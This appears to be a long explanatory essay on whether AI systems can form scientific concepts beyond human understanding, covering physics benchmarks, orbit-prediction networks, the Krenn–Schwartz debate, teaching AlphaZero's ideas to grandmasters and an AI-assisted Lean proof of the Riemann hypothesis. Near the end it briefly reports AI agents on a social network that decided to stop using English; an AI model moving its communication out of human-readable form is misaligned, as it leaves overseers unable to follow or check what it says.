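Another OpenAI project produced 1,147 pages on the theories behind the strong force and a proposed unification of forces. OpenAI described part of it as a completion of the Standard Model. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, so it does not describe the particles in the Standard Model. An outside group had mainly checked that the formal proofs matched the written claims, which can establish that a theorem is correct but not that it is about real particles.

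### Measured ability

Physicists have also tested AI on problems with known answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and other physicists considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web search, at an average cost of $2.33 each, and 46 without it. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found mistakes in the experts' solutions.

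One problem concerns a black hole in a four-dimensional space-time. The expected solution is to find a paper about a similar five-dimensional case, adapt its equations and solve them numerically. This work took one of the earlier paper's authors about a day. Two weaker AI systems used the five-dimensional formulas without changing them.

Earlier tests had suggested that AI was much worse at physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists at Yale and elsewhere to examine six of these tests. Of the 308 errors they attributed to a cause, only 19 were mistakes by the AI, while 194 came from a faulty problem or official answer and 95 from incorrect grading. One grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was √6*P*/18, which is equal.

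After the physicists repaired or removed the faulty questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 32 to 88 per cent on CritPt, a test written by researchers, and from 47 to 79 per cent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The comparisons are not exact, because the corrected tests contain fewer questions, but most of the model's apparent weakness clearly came from faults in the tests.

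Some weaknesses were real, such as using a rule without checking whether it applied. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight, and GPT-5.6-Sol used a rule about the centre of mass to work out where the pieces would land. The rule applies to all the pieces at the same moment, but the pieces can land at different times.

In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to test something closer to discovery. They asked five models to derive published results and to work out what would follow if the theoretical assumptions changed. Scores ranged from 49 to 68 per cent on the published results and from 19 to 74 per cent under the changed assumptions. The best model therefore coped well with unfamiliar conditions, but the models still made conceptual errors, even when they could use tools. The researchers, rather than the models, also chose which assumptions to change.

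### Calculating and forming a concept

Despite these scores, Chandra and colleagues say that AI agents working alone have not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Ansari and colleagues gave several open problems in the field to AI systems similar to ones that had solved open problems in mathematics. The systems made much less progress on the physics and did not fully solve any of the problems.

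Chandra and colleagues attribute the difference to when calculation happens in research. Physicists must first construct a theory, then ask good questions about it and turn those questions into calculations. The paper's 50 problems begin after these steps. The researchers also find that today's agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and tend to propose new problems that people find uninteresting. They admit that this is only their experience and they cannot measure it.

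A well-posed problem already contains the concepts needed to answer it. For example, a teacher can ask a student to calculate the energy needed to break a pair of electrons in a cold metal only after someone has suggested that electrons form pairs there. Forming a new concept changes what the problem is about, and there is no known answer to check whether the change is a good one.

The only problem that Astra missed is closer to looking for a physical law behind measurements, because it presents a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it. None of the five AI systems solved it. Their failure is weak evidence of a general inability, because this is one problem and its solution depends partly on wordplay in the question.

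The difference might also be temporary. Mathematicians form new concepts too, and AI has made far more progress in mathematics, where a computer can often check whether an idea has led to a proof. AI may be behind in physics mainly because feedback there is slower and less certain.

### Orbits without gravity

An experiment with planetary motion shows how a machine can predict well without finding the underlying law. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and the same law also explains falling apples and the tides.

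In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network would take the same step. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network, of the type used in language models, to predict each planet's next position. It predicted the orbits almost perfectly, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

They then gave the network some examples of the force on a planet and trained it further to predict the force in other cases. If it had learned Newton's physics from the orbits, this should have been easy, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used another program to find the formula that best described these predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on the mass of one body and not on distance. When they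 trained a comparison model on the true positions, velocities and masses, the same procedure recovered Newton's law each time.

The network had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for orbits. An earlier network recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data in 2023, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the network had no information about which intervals were close together. It never learned an accurate map of space, so it could not work out the distances that Newton's law requires. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the positions instead, and added small errors during training so that the network learned to recover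 from its own mistakes.

This network predicted orbits well, but it behaved more like Kepler than Newton. When it could see the previous 100 positions, its internal activity closely tracked the length and width of the ellipse, and tracked the force less accurately. The researchers then let the network see only the two most recent positions. Two points are not enough to fix an ellipse. But for a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's laws give

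next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a*(Δ*t*)²,

where *a* is the acceleration that gravity causes. To use this rule, a network has to work out the acceleration, and so in effect the force. With only two positions to go on, the network's internal activity tracked the force almost perfectly.

The network given more positions made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out small errors. Better prediction therefore did not lead to the deeper law. The researchers got Newton's physics by adding a restriction they already knew it obeyed, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it. If a network formed a concept no person had thought of, nobody would know what to look for. Liu and colleagues accept that their network does not output Newton's equations, and say that a further program would have to extract such laws.

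These were small networks trained only on orbits, so they do not show what a large modern system could do. But they show that accurate predictions alone are poor evidence that a machine has discovered a principle, including one humans cannot conceive. The network of Vafa and colleagues predicted orbits very well but understood gravity less than a physics student does.

### Hassabis's 1911 test

Demis Hassabis has proposed asking a machine to derive general relativity from what people knew in 1911, which would directly test whether it can come up with a new concept. Current models can explain general relativity, but they have read thousands of accounts of it. The 1911 cut-off would test whether a machine could produce the theory without having read about it.

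The year is well chosen. In 1911, Einstein used his earlier insight about gravity and acceleration to calculate how much the Sun bends passing starlight. His formula for the angle was

2*GM* / *Rc*²,

where *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius. This is about 0.87 arcseconds, although Einstein's own figure was 0.83. In 1915, with the finished theory, he got

4*GM* / *Rc*²,

or about 1.75 arcseconds, and astronomers measured something close to this during an eclipse in 1919. The extra half comes from the curvature of space, which Einstein had not yet thought of in 1911. A machine that calculated perfectly with the ideas he had then would have agreed with him and been wrong by a factor of two.

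Nobody appears to have run the full test. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich and their colleagues described language models they had trained only on historical texts, the earliest with a cut-off of 1913. But they built these models to study how people thought in the past, not to do physics. The models learned from about 80 billion tokens. Meta's Llama 3, a typical large model from 2024, learned from about 15 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. If a model trained on so little text failed to find general relativity, it might be because it had never learned to reason well.

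There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's. Developers could add mathematics exercises and artificial examples, but the people or machines writing them would know about relativity and might include hints of it. Old books can also carry later introductions and notes, and a single passage on curved space-time could invalidate the test.

The people running the test would also have to avoid questions that give away much of the answer, such as whether gravity might be a form of geometry. They would need to decide what counts as success, too. In 1913, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory that agreed with special relativity and made all bodies fall at the same rate. It was simpler than Einstein's, but it predicted that starlight would not bend, and it got Mercury's orbit wrong. A machine that produced Nordström's theory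 would have formed a new concept of gravity, but it would still have needed the figures for Mercury to discover that the theory was wrong.

If a machine found general relativity, that would be strong evidence that AI can form new physical concepts, but not that any of them are beyond human understanding, since students learn general relativity.

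## Whether people can come to understand what machines find

A person devised general relativity, so naturally other people can learn it. A concept that only a machine had formed might be harder to pass on. The physicists Mario Krenn and Matthew Schwartz disagreed about this in *Nature Reviews Physics* in 2022. Krenn built the program Melvin, and Schwartz has suggested that a theory of everything may be to humans what chess is to cats.

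### Krenn's test for understanding

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. Such an oracle would transform technology, but scientists would still want to know how it reached its predictions.

Krenn and colleagues use a criterion from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks to define what the scientists would be missing. Scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating them exactly. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container makes the molecules hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure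 must rise. The criterion therefore requires intuitive understanding, which is more than representational access.

Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them understand something new. In one case, a computer search for forms of ammonia under high pressure found a stable crystal with alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄, instead of densely packed NH₃. The researchers recognised a familiar acid-base reaction, in which one molecule gives up a hydrogen nucleus to another. Scientists now apply the idea to other matter under pressure without running a simulation. In cases like this, a person supplied the understanding, and Krenn and colleagues found no case in which a machine had understood something new by itself.

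Krenn and colleagues propose two signs that a machine understands a theory. It might recognise the theory's consequences without exact calculation and use them in a new context, or it might pass its understanding on to a human expert. In a test they describe, a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot tell their explanations apart in quality, the teacher understands the theory. They add that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, which "should always be possible", even for ideas far beyond what experts now know.

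They give no argument for this last step. Passing on an insight may be enough to show that a machine has one, but a machine might also have an insight and fail to explain it, just as some good physicists fail to explain theirs in lectures. They allow in a footnote that the student and the referee could in principle be machines too. A theory could then meet the test by passing from one machine to another, without reaching a person.

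*Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) raises the separate question of whether a machine needs to understand anything for people to gain understanding from it. The example of Melvin suggests that it doesn't, since physicists learned a new principle from this program, which only combined parts and calculated the results.

### Schwartz's reply

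In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) considers it a human-centred bias to expect explanations from machines. His example, from his own field, is the identification of top quarks, heavy particles that decay almost at once. Physicists traditionally looked for particular signs in the debris, such as evidence of a W boson, but a neural network trained on simulated collisions identifies top quarks much better. Physicists can extract a handful of familiar quantities from the network, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz thinks its power comes from the part that nobody can extract, and he expects that part to grow.

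Schwartz then turns to symmetry, which many physicists regard as a mark of deep understanding. For instance, the laws of electromagnetism are the same for all observers moving at steady speeds, and this symmetry is central to special relativity. But electric and magnetic fields behave the same way whether or not anyone knows about relativity. He concludes that symmetry matters because it makes physics simpler for people, much as good notation does. Machines may have concepts even more powerful than symmetry that people can never understand.

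Krenn's position reminds Schwartz of a saying, often attributed to Ernest Rutherford, that you do not understand an idea unless you can explain it to a child. Schwartz thinks teaching calculus to a cat is a better comparison, because a child and a Nobel laureate have much the same kind of brain.

The top quark example is weaker than it looks because physicists simulate the collisions with the Standard Model, so the network cannot have discovered physics that the model leaves out. It may just be combining many small clues at once, as in the patterns Noah Smith expects in biology, which people could use without holding them in mind.

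Schwartz also understates the importance of symmetry. In 1918, the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that every continuous symmetry in a wide class of physical laws implies that some quantity stays constant. For example, if the laws do not change with time, total energy stays constant. A machine that accurately predicted systems governed by such laws would have to respect the conservation of energy, so its theory would share at least this much with human physics. That would give people a place to start understanding the theory, though they might not get much further.

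Everyone agrees that teaching the cat would fail. Krenn and Schwartz disagree about whether people stand in the same relation to machines, so the comparison cannot settle the question. The two cases also differ in an important way, because a machine that learned from human explanations has human concepts to build its own explanations from, whereas a physicist and a cat have no such shared source. Minerva, the language model that Schwartz uses to show how well machines learn science, was trained on websites where people explain it.

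### Parameters and synapses

Schwartz supports his view by comparing the parameters of a language model, which are its adjustable numbers, with the synapses of a brain, the connections between its neurons. His main example is PaLM, the Google model on which Minerva was based.

| Brain or model | Synapses or parameters |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | about 1 billion |
| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion |
| Cat | about 10 trillion |
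| Human | about 100 trillion |

The largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate one would match the size of the human brain in a little over two years. The brains of human ancestors took ten million years to triple in size. Schwartz expected models to reach the human level within a few years and pass it by the end of the decade.

PaLM, Schwartz's own example, ranks below a cat on this scale because it has about one nineteenth as many parameters as a cat has synapses, yet he credits machines like it with a "passable understanding of college-level science". If such a system can do calculus, the scale does not show which minds can learn calculus. It therefore gives no reason to think that a model with more parameters than people have synapses would have concepts that people cannot learn. Nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. Counting neurons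 has a similar problem, as the pilot whale shows.

### Prediction without the wish to understand

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) argue that turning AI from a powerful tool into an autonomous scientist is a philosophical problem as well as a technical one. They propose a research programme on how aims such as understanding, curiosity and surprise could apply to artificial scientists.

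The neuroscientist Grace Huckins is less sure that people will keep seeking understanding. Stanford University's *Is data advancing science at the cost of deeper insight?* (2025) describes a prize-winning essay in which Huckins argued that AI and large datasets are producing practical advances without necessarily deepening understanding of the universe. *The Prediction Revolution* (Huckins, 2026) adds that for centuries scientists got better at predicting things as they came to understand them, but AI now lets them predict things they do not understand. They have already used such "oracles" to design possible drugs and to help paralysed people speak again. Huckins asks whether people should still try to understand the universe if prediction alone can improve lives.

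This concerns what people will choose to do, while Schwartz writes about what they are able to do. The two are easy to confuse in practice. If scientists use a machine's results for 20 years and nobody learns the theory behind them, people may be able to understand it but have had no reason to try.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, ran an experiment much like Krenn's test, but in chess rather than physics. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not, then tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's best players.

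When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Its neural network represents each position along the way as a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero preferred one continuation to another because of some concept, and that the concept corresponded to a direction *v* in the space of these numbers. They therefore looked for a *v* such that

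*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ from a rejected one. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. To keep each concept simple, they favoured lists with few entries other than zero. They first tried a simpler version of the method on concepts that people had already named. For the presence of particular pieces, the inequality held in at least 95 per cent of new cases.

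The researchers then narrowed down the candidates:

- They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
- They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating it. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
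- They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if patterns in AlphaZero's games captured it better. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed the last two stages. Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations, with no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

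| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move, bringing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept, and later solved two of the four new ones.

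Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the new puzzles may have been easier. But the marking was strict. Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, and grandmasters often mentioned it in their notes and then played another. At least one concept, which involved valuing space above captured pieces, did not get across. A grandmaster who had found the right move in one of the first puzzles missed it in a later one.

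The grandmasters already knew the elements of these ideas, such as weak pawns and sacrifices. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. People learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, and find it hard to set them aside, whereas AlphaZero never learned them. If Schut and colleagues are right, the grandmasters were correcting a habit of thought, which is much easier than acquiring an entirely new kind of concept.

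Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". Their experiment supports this only for the concepts that passed their filters, one of which required that another network could learn the concept from examples. Many of the discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas, or patterns that applied to a single position. Some may have been impossible for any grandmaster to learn, but Schut and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters only the concepts that passed.

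The student network suggests a way to test who is right when people fail to learn a theory from a machine. Krenn would be inclined to say that the machine had not understood the theory, and Schwartz that people could not understand it. If a second machine with a quite different design learned the theory from the same lessons, then the lessons would have contained what a learner needed, and the human failure would be evidence for Schwartz.

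### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Nobody chose the Riemann hypothesis because its proof would be easy to teach. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It states that a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero only at some already known points and at points on one particular line. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians estimate the number of primes up to *x* with a formula called the logarithmic integral. If the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

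√*x* ln *x* / 8π.

There are 78,498 primes below a million. The estimate is about 130 too high, which is within the formula's error limit of 550. A student who knows logarithms can understand this claim, yet for 167 years nobody could prove it.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean code than people had ever written.

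A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a Lean proof follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran two independent checkers on a Lean proof, and that one accepted it in just over three minutes and the other in about 28.

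A proof checker cannot verify that a theorem's formal statement means what people think it means. Experts had therefore examined the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the day after he released it. At the end of its announcement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), the community said it looked forward to work explaining the new ideas.

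Alpöge needed such work too. He had chosen the general approach, but in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that he was publishing "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) lists higher-rank automorphic forms, highly symmetrical functions that number theorists study, as one of the areas he had not mastered. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

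### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Much of the length was waste. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge admits that the code is "full of garbage" and suggests that a much simpler argument might be possible. He also says that the length news reports gave for a written version, 250,000 pages, was a joke.

Five days after the first release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Someone who read one line a minute for eight hours a day would need 99 years to finish the original and a little over five months for the shortest version.

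A shorter program still needs to be explained. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, summarised the main argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the prime numbers with elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century. One central idea is to construct objects that are divisible by very large numbers but cannot be very large. This is useful because it can force an object to be zero. For example, a whole number divisible by a million is either zero or at least a million in size, so if it is also smaller than a million, it must be zero.

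Others have produced accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, largely with AI, but no independent mathematician has fully reviewed either. Rubinstein also used AI to write a 265-page draft, which still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results, according to Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026). Two weeks after the announcement, specialists had an outline of the argument and were working on the details.

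Terence Tao had predicted in March that proving the hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein's outline looks more like a new connection, but this judgement is provisional because Understanding AI noted soon after the announcement that the proof was too long and rough for anyone to say what new ideas it contained.

The proof is much better evidence of a limit on what people can discover. Brian Conrey, an expert on the hypothesis, said he didn't think any human had been close to finding this argument, though he expected simpler ones to exist, according to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026). Even so, Alessandro Maria Masullo may have found a different route without AI, in a 900-page draft proof that mathematicians are still working through.

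### Long proofs and inconceivable ideas

A proof can contain no difficult ideas and still be far too long for anyone to read. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them. A patient person could follow any one of the cases. Similarly, each step of a Lean proof must be simple enough for a small program to check, and a person could check any one step after looking up the definitions it uses.

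The harder part is seeing why the steps lead to the result. Rubinstein's 15 steps suggest that mathematicians can do this for Claude's proof by grouping its steps into lemmas, as they usually do. This may not work for every proof, because some short true statements have no short proof. Suppose a formula could take the length of any provable statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then settle whether a statement was provable by trying every proof up to that length, but Church and Turing showed that no procedure can settle this for every statement. So for any such formula, some short statements need proofs longer than it allows.

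Some of those proofs are too long for any machine. Others would fit in a computer but take a person more than a career to read, and if they had no useful structure, people might never understand why the result was true. But the machine might not understand why either, since having a longer list of correct steps is different from having a concept that people lack.

### Checking without understanding

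People often rely on machines they don't understand. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of chess engines, whose best moves even grandmasters sometimes cannot explain. Players trust the engines because the engines win. A chimpanzee could also learn to rely on a keeper who is always right about where the food is, so trust based on results does not distinguish people from chimpanzees.

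People did much more with the Riemann hypothesis. They understood the question before anyone could answer it, and they wrote the programs that checked the proof. They knew what could still be wrong after the programs had finished, so they compared the proved theorem with the original statement of the hypothesis. Some then began to learn the argument. Chimpanzees cannot state what atomic theory claims or devise a test of it, so humans are clearly not in the chimpanzee's position with respect to this result.

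But mathematics is a favourable case, because people chose the problem. Lean can guarantee that a theorem follows from its axioms, but someone must understand the statement to know what the machine has proved. If a machine proved a theorem about objects that nobody could make sense of, proof checkers would still accept it, but people would have learned only that some string of symbols follows from others. Martin Rees expects the limit of human understanding to involve a problem that people aren't aware of. Successes with problems that people posed provide little evidence about that possibility.

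In physics, experiments could partly take the place of Lean. A machine might use a theory that people cannot conceive to predict that a needle will point to 4.7. People could check the prediction by looking at the needle, even though they could not check the reasoning. If the prediction was right, they would at least know that the machine had something worth trying to learn.

### Whether the gap will widen

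Today's examples may also come from a brief period in which machines are only slightly ahead. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a chess tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. By 2017, AlphaZero was so strong that a human partner could add nothing. Asimov Press expects science to go the same way, and possibly further, because a scientific AI could change the concepts that scientists use, while a chess engine cannot change how the pieces move. Scientists took generations to absorb frameworks such as evolution, but AI systems might go through several such changes in a few years.

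Machines that worked mainly with one another would also have less reason to use human concepts. In January 2026, users registered more than 2.5 million AI agents on Moltbook, a social network only for AI, and some of the agents decided to stop using English. Asimov Press concedes that little of what the agents wrote resembled science.

People might be able to understand every theory that machines produce and still fall behind. Suppose each new theory builds on the last and takes a person a year to learn, and machines produce two a year. After a 40-year career, a scientist would have learned 40 theories and the machines would have produced 80. The scientist could have understood any of the other 40 with more time, so none of them would be inconceivable, but many would stay out of reach in practice. People could not solve this by dividing up the work, because nobody could start on the fiftieth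 theory without learning the first 49.

Better explanations could help people understand what machines find, since people do not have to retrace how a machine made a discovery. Students now learn in a few years what physicists took centuries to work out, and Claude helped cut its own proof to less than half a per cent of its original length in five days. Whether machines will make their discoveries easier to learn as fast as they make new ones is unknown. Schwartz predicts that the unexplained part of what machines do can only grow, but his evidence comes from a single kind of task in particle physics.

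### Discoveries that nobody reads

Even results that people could understand may go unread. In October 2026, OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once. If a specialist needed a month to understand each one, all of them would take about 59 years of work. Asimov Press worries that useful discoveries will be buried in more AI output than any institution can sort through. It also argues that people cannot use a discovery they cannot interpret.

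The last claim is too strong, as one of the essay's own examples shows. Trials found that the diabetes drug metformin helps patients, so doctors have prescribed it for about 70 years without fully knowing how it works. An unexplained discovery can be useful if somebody can test its effects, as with a drug, a battery material or a protein structure. But if a theory of quantum gravity made no measurable predictions and nobody could understand it, people would have no way to use it and no reason to believe it.

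Asimov Press proposes new archives where scientists could question machine findings, and AI systems built to explain discoveries instead of making them. The readable accounts of the Riemann proof are an early attempt at this. Lean checks the code, but no program checks whether a thousand pages of prose describe the code correctly. A fluent explanation could contain a mistake and still leave readers feeling they had understood. Alpöge said he was unwilling to attach "any slop writeup" to the problem, which is partly why he published only the code. Krenn's referee would be useful for catching such mistakes, because a student who had learned a faulty explanation would probably fail when asked to apply it to something new.
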